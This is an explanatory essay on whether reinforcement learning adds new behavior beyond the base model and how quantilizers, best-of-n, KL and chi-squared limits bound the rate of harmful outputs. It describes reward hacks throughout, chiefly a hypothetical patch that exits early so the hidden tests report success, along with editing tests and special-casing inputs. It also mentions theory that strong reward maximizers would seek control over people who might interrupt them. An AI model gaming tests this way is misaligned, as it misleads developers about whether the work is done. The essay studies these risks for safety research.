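# What the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new behavior implies for the safety of mild optimization

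## Base models, reinforcement learning and mild optimization

Companies usually train large language models in stages. A model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Developers often require the model to stay close to what it was at the start of this stage, even as it learns to earn more reward. They do this partly for safety, because they have some idea of how the earlier model behaves and much less idea of what a model shaped purely by its score would do.

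Probability theory partly answers when a model's closeness to its base model is a good reason to expect safety. The rest of the answer depends on an empirical dispute that began among researchers asking whether reinforcement learning makes models better at reasoning. Some researchers think it only makes a model do more often what it could already do, while others think it can find solutions the base model would practically never have produced. They have argued mostly about mathematics problems and code, but the same question applies to harmful shortcuts, which are also a kind of solution.

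### A coding task and its test program

The base model is the model before reinforcement learning. Researchers use the term loosely, both for a model that has only learned to predict text and for one that has also been trained on worked examples. It matters for safety arguments because it is the reference point for measuring how much reinforcement learning has changed the model. A policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over outputs, or over sequences of actions. A language model given the same prompt a thousand times will write many different answers, and its policy is the probability of each possible answer.

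Suppose a model must repair a function that counts the days between two dates but miscounts in leap years. The model receives the code and a description of the fault, and it returns a patch. A test program, hidden from the model, then runs the patched function on twenty pairs of dates. The reward is 1 if the program reports success and 0 otherwise. Real training tasks are similar. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers usually take a fault and its repair from a public code repository, restore the repository to its state before the repair, and score the model with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code.

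Training on such a reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of an open language model and uses a checking program where earlier methods used a learned model of human preferences. The model writes, say, sixteen patches for the date function, and two of them pass. An update to the model's parameters makes those two more likely and the fourteen failures less likely, and training moves on to other tasks before eventually returning to this one. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) points out that training can only reinforce what the model samples, so a kind of patch that never turns up never earns a reward. But each update changes what turns up next, so a long run can in principle lead step by step to outputs the base model would almost never have produced directly.

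A reward hack is an output that earns the reward without doing the intended task. For the date function, one hack is a patch that makes the program exit with the success code before any test runs. *Coding or Cheating?* lists this early exit among the known tricks, along with deleting or editing the tests and writing special cases for the test inputs. The early exit leaves the leap-year fault in place but still earns a reward of 1, so the update strengthens it just as it would strengthen a correct repair.

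### Why maximization worries people

When the model can repair a fault honestly, the early exit earns no more reward than the repair, but when it cannot, the early exit may be the only output that earns any reward. A policy that earned the highest possible reward over thousands of tasks would therefore have to use the hack on faults it could not repair, wherever the test program let it through. Better programming alone might raise the reward from 60% to 80%, but if some of the tasks are too hard for the model, reaching 100% would require hacks as well.

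The general worry is similar, but the stakes are higher. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) collect several theoretical results suggesting that extremely successful reward maximization is itself a bad sign. One result is that when resources are limited and an objective leaves some features out, optimizing the listed features can do arbitrary damage to the unlisted ones. Another is that any behavior that makes long-term reward nearly certain must include extensive control over whatever might interrupt it, including people. These results depend on assumptions about very capable agents acting in the world, and a patch that quits early is far from that case. But they explain why some safety researchers would prefer a system that optimizes less strongly to one with a slightly better objective.

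Mild optimization is the name for this approach: improve on a base model while deliberately limiting how hard the system pursues the objective.

### Quantilizers, best-of-n and the KL penalty

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the idea precise in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Her example, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is a system meant to make money on the stock market, with an objective that ignores whether the market crashes as a result. A maximizer has no reason to avoid the crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks those actions by the objective and picks at random from the top fraction q. This makes its choice useful while keeping it close to what a person would ordinarily do. If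 people almost never reduce cancer rates by giving patients some other fatal illness, a quantilizer will rarely do so either, however well that action scores on a badly written objective.

Taylor also considered satisficing, an older proposal in which an agent settles for any action that scores above some threshold. The usual objection is that a satisficer might reach its threshold by building a maximizer and handing it the job. A quantilizer has some protection against this, as long as handing the job to a maximizer is very unlikely under the starting distribution.

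To put invented numbers on the date function example, suppose the base model writes 10,000 patches, 1,000 of them pass the tests, and one of those is the early exit. Suppose the score also favors fast programs, so the early exit ranks first because it runs almost no code. A maximizer always picks it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random among the 1,000 passing patches, so it picks the early exit once in a thousand tries on average, which is ten times the base model's rate. An output's amplification factor is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base model. For this quantilizer, no output's factor can exceed 10. Taylor's guarantee that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected cost of its starting distribution follows from that cap. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, compares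 the method to drawing an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, where one need not inspect every apple.

Quantilization transfers easily to language models, because a language model is already a distribution that one can sample from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post that expands on Taylor's paper, describes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model as a natural way to build a quantilizer.

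Best-of-n is cruder and much easier to run. It draws n outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1 this is the same as the base model, and a larger n optimizes the objective more strongly. In the date example, best-of-10 returns the early exit about once in a thousand tries, much like the quantilizer. Best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time, because the early exit is probably among the 10,000 outputs and scores higher than the rest.

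Both methods leave the base model as it is and select among its outputs. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it needs a different kind of limit, and the common choice is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In words, this is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier the trained policy makes each output than the base model does. For a prompt x, a trained policy π and a base model π₀,

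$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Cohen and colleagues interpret it by imagining an observer who watches the trained policy act without knowing which of the two policies it is. The divergence is the amount of evidence for the right answer that the observer should expect to gather.

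If the base model takes the early exit once in 10,000 attempts, a policy that takes it half the time, and otherwise writes what the base model would have written, is 3.9 nats from the base model. A policy that always takes it is 9.2 nats away.

In training, the model maximizes its reward minus some multiple of this divergence, so a larger multiple penalizes departure more heavily. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty: a policy that maximizes a learned reward alone may exploit the errors in it. A KL budget applies the same idea as an upper limit on the divergence, measured in nats. A budget can seem tighter than it is, because training programs usually compute the penalty per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), while any harm comes from the whole output. Spread over a patch of 2,000 tokens, the 3.9 nats that allow a hack in every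 second attempt come to about 0.002 per token. A budget therefore means little unless it specifies what it covers, and a safety argument needs it to cover the whole episode.

Not every developer applies such a limit. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent RLVR methods drop the KL penalty to allow larger shifts in the policy. A model trained that way may still end up near its base model, but the objective does not penalize it for moving away.

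The base model's own behavior also matters, because staying close to it is reassuring only to the extent that it seldom does harm. Cohen and colleagues describe the KL penalty as an instruction not to do anything "I" wouldn't do, where "I" is a model that imitates people. The trusted policy is that of the demonstrators, the people whose conduct one is willing to rely on, and a base model only approximates it. *Embedded Agency* raises the same difficulty for quantilizers when it asks where trusted distributions are supposed to come from.

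### What "new" can mean

To test whether reinforcement learning adds new behavior, researchers give the base model and the trained model the same problems and sample many answers from each. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It is ordinary accuracy when k is 1, but when k is in the hundreds or thousands it comes closer to measuring whether the model can produce a correct answer at all.

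Sharpening is the hypothesis that reinforcement learning only reweights behavior the base model already produces often enough to be found. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k at large k. Expansion is the hypothesis that reinforcement learning reaches solutions the base model would practically never sample. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) calls this "discovery" and presents it as the direct opposite of sharpening. Papers also measure expansion differently. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) uses the term when training raises pass@k at large k, whereas Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, count the questions that only the trained model solves within a fixed number of attempts. The dispute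 is far from settled, and *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) still describes earlier work as divided over what this kind of training changes.

In a trivial, literal sense, a trained model does nothing new, because its base model could already produce any finite text. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token with a formula that never gives exactly zero, so the product along any finite sequence is also positive, unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens. In this sense, the repair of the date function, the early exit and a page of gibberish were all in the base model before training. Yue and colleagues concede that, on their own measure, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would find a correct solution if k were astronomically large. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a KL penalty rules out any output to which the reference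 model gives zero probability. This excludes practically nothing when the reference model is a language model.

So "new" has to mean "too rare to turn up in practice", and the two camps disagree about how rare. Wu and colleagues describe many correct answers as so improbable that they are "effectively invisible" to anyone drawing a finite number of samples. If the base model writes a particular patch once in a thousand attempts, a tester who draws 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model writes it once in a billion attempts, that chance falls to one in a million, and the tester will almost certainly report that the base model cannot write it.

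Some behaviors are within the base model's reach but too rare for a test to find. A patch with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear in a test of a thousand attempts. A training run that samples ten million attempts at similar tasks will produce such a patch about ten times, and each time the update will make it more likely. A tester would call the result new, even though the run only reweighted something it sampled from a model very like the base model. Some of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning sharpens existing behavior or adds new behavior may depend on how rare a behavior must be in the base model to count as new.

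Pass@k also counts solved problems regardless of how the model solved them. An early exit counts as a pass if the test program accepts it. A model could move from honest repairs to hacks on the same set of tasks without any change in its pass@k.

### Two inferences about safety

If sharpening is true, risk bounds stated relative to the base model should roughly hold. Training would only make the base model's existing behaviors more frequent, a quantilizer or KL budget would limit the increase, and a harm that was extremely rare before training would stay rare. Parts of this reasoning are in print. Cohen and colleagues say that under a KL penalty, very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy remain very unlikely, though they go on to explain why they find this less comforting than it sounds. EleutherAI, a research group, makes a related point in a post on indicators of reward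 hacking. If a model hacks so rarely that even a full training run's attempts are very unlikely to include one hack, the run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker. EleutherAI adds that rates this low are hard to estimate.

If reinforcement learning does add new behavior, a small KL budget no longer guarantees safety. A developer could test the base model for weeks without seeing an early exit, and training may still produce one, by the same process that produces a proof nobody had seen the base model write. The base model's good behavior would then be a poor guide to the trained model's.

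Nobody seems to have argued either inference in full, and both have a weak step. The arithmetic of KL divergence holds whichever camp is right. Making a one-in-a-billion output routine takes about 21 nats, so a budget of 5 nats for the whole episode rules it out. Expansion does cast doubt on whether the budgets developers actually use are small enough to do this, and on whether anyone can know the base model's rate for a harm that no one has seen it produce. The sharpening inference requires sharpening to hold for reward hacks too, but the evidence for sharpening comes from correct answers to mathematics and coding problems.

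## How much harm each limit on departure from the base model allows

A trained policy limited to a KL divergence of 5 nats from the base model can produce an output in up to about 27% of attempts even if the base model produces it only once in a billion. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of the base model's outputs has a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats, yet it produces the same output at most once in ten million attempts. Because policies with similar KL divergences can differ this much, a safety argument has to specify which quantity it limits as well as how tightly.

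H is a harmful event, such as the early exit. The base rate of harm, p(H), is the probability of H under the base model, and π(H) is its probability under the new policy. For a single output y, p(y) is short for the base probability π₀(y | x).

### The quantilizer's cap

The outputs in the top fraction q have a total probability of q under the base model. A quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q, so that they sum to 1, and gives every output below the cutoff probability zero. An output y that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which is at most p(y)/q, where p(y) is its probability under the base model. So no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.

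Now let c(y) be the cost of an output, and suppose that no cost is negative. Multiplying both sides of the cap by c(y) and adding up over all outputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y p(y)\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[c].$$

The policy's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base model's. If harmful outputs have a cost of 1 and all others have a cost of 0, this becomes π(H) ≤ p(H)/q, where π(H) and p(H) are the probabilities that the policy and the base model produce a harmful output. The method is attractive because the bound holds even when nobody knows the costs, and the costs that worry people are the ones they forgot to specify.

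Conversely, if a policy's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base model's for every possible nonnegative cost, it must respect the cap on every output, because the cost might fall entirely on any one output. Among policies that respect the cap, the quantilizer scores highest on the objective. It gives the best output as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out. Taylor's result therefore also shows that no other policy with the same safety guarantee scores higher.

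### When quantilizing is the wrong choice

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's theorems and examines what happens when their assumptions fail. Carey splits the true value of an action into the reward the designer wrote down and a hidden remainder, and he assumes that the demonstrators' hidden losses average at most k. If the remainder can only do harm, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of actions is guaranteed an average true value of at least that fraction's average written reward minus k/q.

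Suppose, as an invented example, that k is 1 and that the written reward averages 10 over everything people would do, 30 over their top tenth of actions and 50 over their top hundredth. Imitating people guarantees 10 − 1 = 9. A quantilizer guarantees 30 − 10 = 20 with q = 0.1, but only 50 − 100 = −50 with q = 0.01. Choosing q well therefore requires some idea of k. If the written reward were nearly the same for every action, the best choice would be q = 1, which is plain imitation.

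The theorem assumes that the hidden part never helps, and its guarantee can fail otherwise. Suppose half of what people do carries a hidden harm of 100 and the other half a hidden benefit of 100. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might select exactly the harmful half. Carey extends the theorem to hidden benefits of at most c by subtracting a further (1 − q)c/q from the guarantee. In this example, that term is 100, which equals the loss.

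If hidden benefits have no limit but no action can do more than a known amount of hidden harm, either maximizing or exact imitation gives the best guarantee, and no intermediate quantilizer beats it. With the numbers above and a hidden harm of at most 20, maximizing guarantees 60 − 20 = 40, which beats the 9 from imitation. If the harm could reach 100, maximizing would guarantee only −40, and imitation would be better. Carey proves that if hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation guarantees anything.

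Which case is realistic depends on the task. Treating a reward hack as purely harmful seems reasonable for the date function, because a patch that passes the tests without fixing the fault has no hidden benefit. The assumption is less clearly reasonable for a system that acts in the world for months, whose ordinary actions may have large side effects, both good and bad.

Carey also ran experiments in three simulated environments with deliberately flawed rewards. One environment rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. In all three, agents trained on the flawed reward exploited it, and the quantilizers did better than those agents. Compared with plain imitation, the strictest quantilizer did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two environments. One of those two, a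 pinball game, was the only environment where the theorem's assumptions held. Carey built his quantilizers by training networks on the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy the theorem describes, and the guarantee doesn't cover approximation errors.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n also caps expected harm. It can return an output only if that output is among the n draws, and the chance of this is at most n times the output's probability on a single draw. No output becomes more than n times as likely as under the base model, so the expected harm is at most n times the base model's, just as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

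Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution when no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then

$$\pi(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

The two quantities differ by p(y), and the curve xⁿ is never steeper than n between 0 and 1, which gives the cap again. The formula also shows that higher-ranked outputs are amplified more. With n = 100, a rare output at the very top of the ranking becomes almost 100 times as likely, while one at the edge of the top 1% becomes about 37 times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would make both 100 times as likely.

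For the KL divergence, researchers had long treated the expression ln n − (n − 1)/n as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, from the base model, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The expression is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that n draws rarely contain a repeat, as with long texts. For n = 100 it gives 3.6 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the result to rewards that give several outputs the same score.

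RLVR's pass-or-fail rewards normally produce such ties. If a tenth of the base model's patches pass the tests and best-of-n chooses at random among those that pass, no patch becomes more than ten times as likely, even with a million draws. If the only patch that passes is the early exit, which the base model produces one time in a million, that patch can become up to a million times as likely.

### What a KL budget allows

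Reinforcement learning with a KL budget K has no built-in cap on the amplification factor. The budget still limits π(H), though much more loosely. The derivation returns to the observer who tries to tell the two policies apart. An observer who learns only whether H happened cannot expect to gather more evidence than one who reads the whole output. In other words, merging outcomes into "H" and "not H" cannot raise the divergence, so

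$$K \;\ge\; \pi(H)\ln\frac{\pi(H)}{p(H)} + \bigl(1-\pi(H)\bigr)\ln\frac{1-\pi(H)}{1-p(H)}.$$

The right-hand side is at least π(H) ln(1/p(H)) minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability π(H). That entropy never exceeds ln 2. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(H) \;\le\; \frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln\bigl(1/p(H)\bigr)}.$$

In *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) merge outcomes in this way to derive a more general inequality, which implies the same formula. They also show that merging outcomes gives the best possible bound on an event's probability in terms of this kind of divergence.

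For a harm with a base rate of one in a million and a limit of 3.6 nats, the divergence of best-of-100, the bound on the harm's probability is (3.6 + ln 2) / ln 1,000,000 = 4.3 / 13.8, or 31%. A policy can come close to this bound. One that commits the harm 30.6% of the time, and otherwise writes what the base model would have written, has a divergence of 3.6 nats. Best-of-100 has the same divergence but commits the harm at most 0.01% of the time, about 3,000 times less often.

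This is because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probabilities and the base model's. Making an event 300,000 times as likely adds only 12.6 to its log ratio, and the average weights that 12.6 by how often the policy produces the event. A policy can therefore leave nearly all of its behavior unchanged and use the entire KL budget on one rare event. Making the event rarer in the base model helps only a little, because the bound depends on the logarithm of p(H).

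Tightening the budget does help, but the budget has to become very small. Keeping this one-in-a-million harm below 1% takes a budget of about 0.08 nats for the whole episode, and keeping it below the 0.01% that best-of-100 allows takes about 0.0004 nats. (Those figures come from the first inequality above. The simpler formula is too crude for small budgets: even at K = 0, where the two policies are identical, it would allow 5%.)

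Developers often average the divergence over prompts as well, so a policy can also concentrate its departure on some of them. A policy that always commits the one-in-a-million harm on a given prompt diverges from the base model by 13.8 nats on that prompt. It could do this on 26% of prompts, behave exactly like the base model on the rest, and still average 3.6 nats.

Whether training would produce such a policy depends on the reward. Suppthe penalty is β times the divergence. Beirami and colleagues and Mroueh both use the known form of the ideal policy, the one that maximizes reward minus penalty. It multiplies each output's base probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ideal policy can't amplify any output's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β), but this cap is extremely sensitive to β. For example,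 if the one-in-a-million hack earns a reward of 1 and every other output earns 0, the ideal policy uses the hack 2.2% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.05. Heavy-tailed errors in the reward can remove the protection altogether.

### Limiting the average squared ratio

Between a cap on every output and a cap on the average logarithm there is a third option, which is to limit the average of the squared ratio π(y)/p(y) over the base model's outputs. This average equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The probability π(H) is the base model's average of the ratio, counted only where H occurs, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

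$$\pi(H) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\,\mathbf{1}_H\right] \;\le\; \sqrt{p(H)\,(1+\chi^2)}.$$

Mroueh shows that χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) for best-of-n, so the mean squared ratio is at most n²/(2n − 1), or about 50 when n is 100. This limits the probability of the one-in-a-million harm to √(0.000001 × 50), or about 0.7%. The policy that commits the harm 30.6% of the time with a KL divergence of 3.6 nats has a mean squared ratio of about 94,000, so a limit of 50 would exclude it.

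The following table compares the limits, each set at the value for best-of-100.

| Limit on the new policy | Highest π(H) when p(H) is one in a million | Highest π(H) when p(H) is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification factor of at most 100 | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| Mean squared ratio of at most about 50 | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| KL divergence of at most 3.6 nats | 31% | 21% |

Each figure is close to the highest probability of harm that a policy within the limit could reach. When the harm is a thousand times rarer under the base model, as in the second column of percentages, the bound from the ratio cap falls a thousandfold and the chi-squared bound about thirtyfold, but the KL bound falls only from 31% to 21%.

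These limits belong to one family. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026), an information theory paper, gives a single inequality for the Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order α greater than 1. In it, π(H) shrinks in proportion to p(H) raised to the power (α − 1)/α. The power is 1 at infinite order, which gives the ratio cap, and one half at order 2, which gives the chi-squared bound. As the order approaches 1, the divergence becomes the KL divergence and the power falls to zero, which is why a KL budget requires a separate argument and why a low base rate lowers the resulting bound so little. As the order rises above 2, the bound approaches the ratio cap fairly quickly. At order 10, using Mroueh's bound for best-of-100, the one-in-a-million harm has a probability of at most 0.02%.

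### Chi-squared regularization in practice

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose penalizing the chi-squared divergence during training instead of the KL divergence. They observe that designers choose a flawed reward because it tracks the true one under ordinary behavior, so they define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the base policy's states and actions. They say reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy.

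Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

This follows from writing the proxy as r times the true reward plus an error uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. The error has variance 1 − r². By the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before, moving to the new policy can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

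The guarantee requires a good proxy. If the proxy's scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-100 raises the average score by about 2.5 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9 between the proxy and the true reward, the subtracted term is 3.1, so the theorem does not rule out a fall in the true reward. The correlation must exceed about 0.93 for the theorem to guarantee a gain. Because this is a worst-case bound, a weaker proxy may still produce a gain.

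Laidlaw and colleagues attribute chi-squared's advantage over KL to how heavily each divergence penalizes a large ratio between an output's probability under the trained policy and under the base model. The KL penalty grows in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. Both are averages over the trained policy's outputs, and an output that training has made 10,000 times as likely counts as about 9 in the KL average and about 10,000 in the chi-squared average.

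They tested both penalties in a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, a glucose-monitoring task, a small grid world and a language model trained on a learned model of human preferences. Without a penalty, training on the proxy lowered the true reward below the base policy's in all five. For the language model, the true reward was 16.4 under the base policy and 9.2 after unpenalized training. It reached 16.8 with the KL penalty and 16.9 with the chi-squared penalty, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with KL. Chi-squared did clearly better in the grid world, scoring 9.2 against 7.1 for the best KL variant, but a KL penalty gave the best result in the pandemic simulator. They used the best penalty strength for each method in these comparisons, and they report that chi-squared also did well over a wider range of strengths. That may matter more in practice, because a developer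 who cannot measure the true reward cannot tune the penalty against it.

The choice of what to penalize often mattered more than the choice of divergence. In the four environments other than the language model, penalizing changes in the distribution of states and actions a policy encounters worked better than penalizing changes in its choice at each step, since small changes can compound over many steps. But nobody can compute the divergence between these distributions directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a second network to tell the trained policy's behavior from the base policy's. Training therefore controls only an estimate of the true divergence, to which the theorem applies.

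### What the theorems take as given

All these bounds are theorems about pairs of probability distributions, so they hold whether reinforcement learning sharpens existing behavior or adds new behavior. Suppose training raises the frequency of a solution from one in a billion attempts to half of all attempts. The amplification factor is then 500 million, and the divergence is at least 9.7 nats. Any limit loose enough to permit that change would permit the same increase in a harmful output that started out equally rare.

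Each bound holds only under its hypotheses and depends on inputs that someone has to supply. A quantilizer or best-of-n fixes the amplification factor by construction, whereas a reinforcement learning run may have a small factor, or a small divergence, only if training happens to leave the base model mostly unchanged. The bounds limit harm when the departure from the base model is small, but they don't imply that a large departure is harmful. For example, a model that learns to write every correct patch in one fixed format will have an enormous amplification factor for those texts without doing any harm.

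The remaining input is the base rate of harm, and an error in it changes how much harm each limit allows. Suppose a developer believes the base model commits some harm once in a million attempts, but the true rate is once in a thousand. The ratio cap for best-of-100 then allows harm in up to 10% of attempts, not the 0.01% the developer calculated, and a budget of 3.6 nats allows up to 62%, not 31%.

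## The case that training only reweights the base model, so the bounds roughly hold

If reinforcement learning only reweights outputs that the base model already writes fairly often, then in the ideal case the base model's success rate caps the amplification factor, so nobody has to impose a cap.

### Conditioning on success

Let s be the probability that a single output from the base model earns a reward of 1. Conditioning the base model on success means discarding every output that fails and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. Each successful output becomes exactly 1/s times as likely as before. The result is a quantilizer with q = s, because when the objective only separates passes from failures, the top fraction s of outputs is the set of passes.

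The quantilizer's bound then gives

$$\pi(H) \le \frac{p(H)}{s}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \ln\frac{1}{s},$$

where the second equation holds because every output the new policy can produce has the same log ratio.

There are good reasons to expect training to move toward this distribution. A developer could reach it by sampling until an output passes and training the model to imitate the outputs that passed. The ideal policy under a KL penalty also approaches it as the penalty weakens. In the limit, only passing outputs remain, and they keep their relative probabilities because they all earn the same reward.

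For a harm that the base model commits once in a million attempts, the last column of the table shows the highest possible rate given only the KL divergence, based on the inequality from the previous section.

| Base success rate s | Amplification factor | KL divergence | Highest π(H) if training only conditions on success | Highest π(H) from the KL divergence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2.3 nats | 0.001% | 20% |
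| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 0.1% | 55% |

Knowing that training only reweights the base model is therefore much more useful than knowing that the divergence is small. On the easier task, it lowers the bound by a factor of about 20,000.

The bound is loosest on hard tasks. If the base model already succeeds 90% of the time, no output can become more than about 1.1 times as likely, but training has little left to improve. Developers most want reinforcement learning for tasks where the base success rate s is low, which makes 1/s large. Outputs are amplified less if training stops before the model succeeds every time. For example, raising the success rate from 10% to 60% while keeping the relative proportions of successful outputs the same makes each one six times as likely, compared with a maximum of ten.

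### How often the base model can already solve the problem

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a mathematics-specialized Qwen model and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They tested these on six benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to competition problems. They also tested two coding models and one that reads images. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem on the smaller or harder benchmarks and 128 on most others.

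With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher in every case. As the number of attempts (k) rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The pattern was the same on code and visual problems.

They also counted which problems each version could solve at all. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem American competition paper, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the 7-billion-parameter base model and its trained version solved the same 63.3% of problems. The base model alone solved another 13.3%, the trained model alone solved none, and neither solved the remaining 23.3%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with 128 attempts each, the trained model alone solved 1.0% and the base model alone 3.6%.

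The 1.0% is only five of the 500 problems, but it is a quarter of the 20 that the base model had failed on. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report in *MATH-Beyond* that existing base models solve nearly all of both benchmarks with about 1,024 draws. They take this as a sign that current training mostly sharpens what the base model can already do. It also means that these benchmarks contain few problems that could reveal new abilities.

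Some correct answers at large k could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly 1,024 times would hit the right one on about 64% of problems. Yue and colleagues point out that guessing can hardly pass the unit tests on their coding benchmarks, where base models also outperformed trained models at large k. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one valid derivation for five of six such problems, setting aside one ambiguous case, and the trained model had one for four of six. This is reassuring, though six problems is a small sample.

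Their own training runs bear more directly on the safety question because they left out the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from the base model. Over 450 steps of training on competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's average success rate on those problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. Even without the penalty, training made the model much more reliable without widening the set of problems it could solve.

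Yue and colleagues limit the claim to current methods in the open-source community and say that discovering new strategies remains an open challenge. They also tested one near-frontier model, Mistral's Magistral-Medium. It solved about seven more AIME 2024 problems than its starting model at k = 1, but the gap narrowed steadily as k grew. They argue that the space of possible texts is so large that training depends on the base model to produce plausible attempts, and that an attempt far from anything the base model would produce is usually nonsense and gets no reward. Some other groups report that longer training does expand the set of solvable problems.

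### Finishing, reliability and reach

Many of the models that Yue and colleagues tested answer fairly briefly. Newer models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, and one that runs out of its token allowance scores zero however good its reasoning was. In the single-author preprint *What Outcome RL Buys* (October 2026), Shan Yang separates the effect of running out of tokens from real improvement. The study compares 20 publicly released models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning models they started from, using eight answers per problem.

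Yang splits each change in accuracy into three parts. "Finishing" is answering before the tokens run out. "Reliability" is being right more often once finished. "Reach" is the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the trained model did the same. The subtraction is needed because a model that solves a problem one time in twenty can easily fail all eight attempts.

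With tight limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Sixteen of the models had trained with limits high enough that their starting models nearly always finished. Reliability on physics problems rose in all sixteen, while reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics sets.

Yang then checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. For 121 of them, Yang gave the starting models 56 more attempts per problem, and they solved 87. In another 22, the trained model was no longer the only one to succeed when Yang generated fresh answers from both models, and in nine the answers differed only in form. That left three cases that only the trained model had solved. Yang read the other 23 cases without resampling and found two more, for a total of five, or 3.5% of the 144.

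In a smaller experiment, Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 60 hard problems. Its success rate on those problems rose from 10% to 28%, but it did not improve on 293 other hard problems. Reward seems to have helped where the model had already found a solution by chance, as the reweighting view predicts.

I would not rely on the 2.1 points alone, because reach is defined strictly. It excludes problems that the starting model never solved but on which it ran out of tokens at least once, and those account for between a tenth and a third of the gain. Counting them as unsolved would raise the reach of one model, ProRL v2, to 6.7 points at its own token limit. ProRL v2 had unusually long training and accounts for two of the five wins that survived. The main physics set also contains only problems that one particular model could sometimes solve, although reach stayed below 2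 points on a harder set without that filter. Language models read most of the derivations, and a human checked only a sample.

### Getting the gain without training

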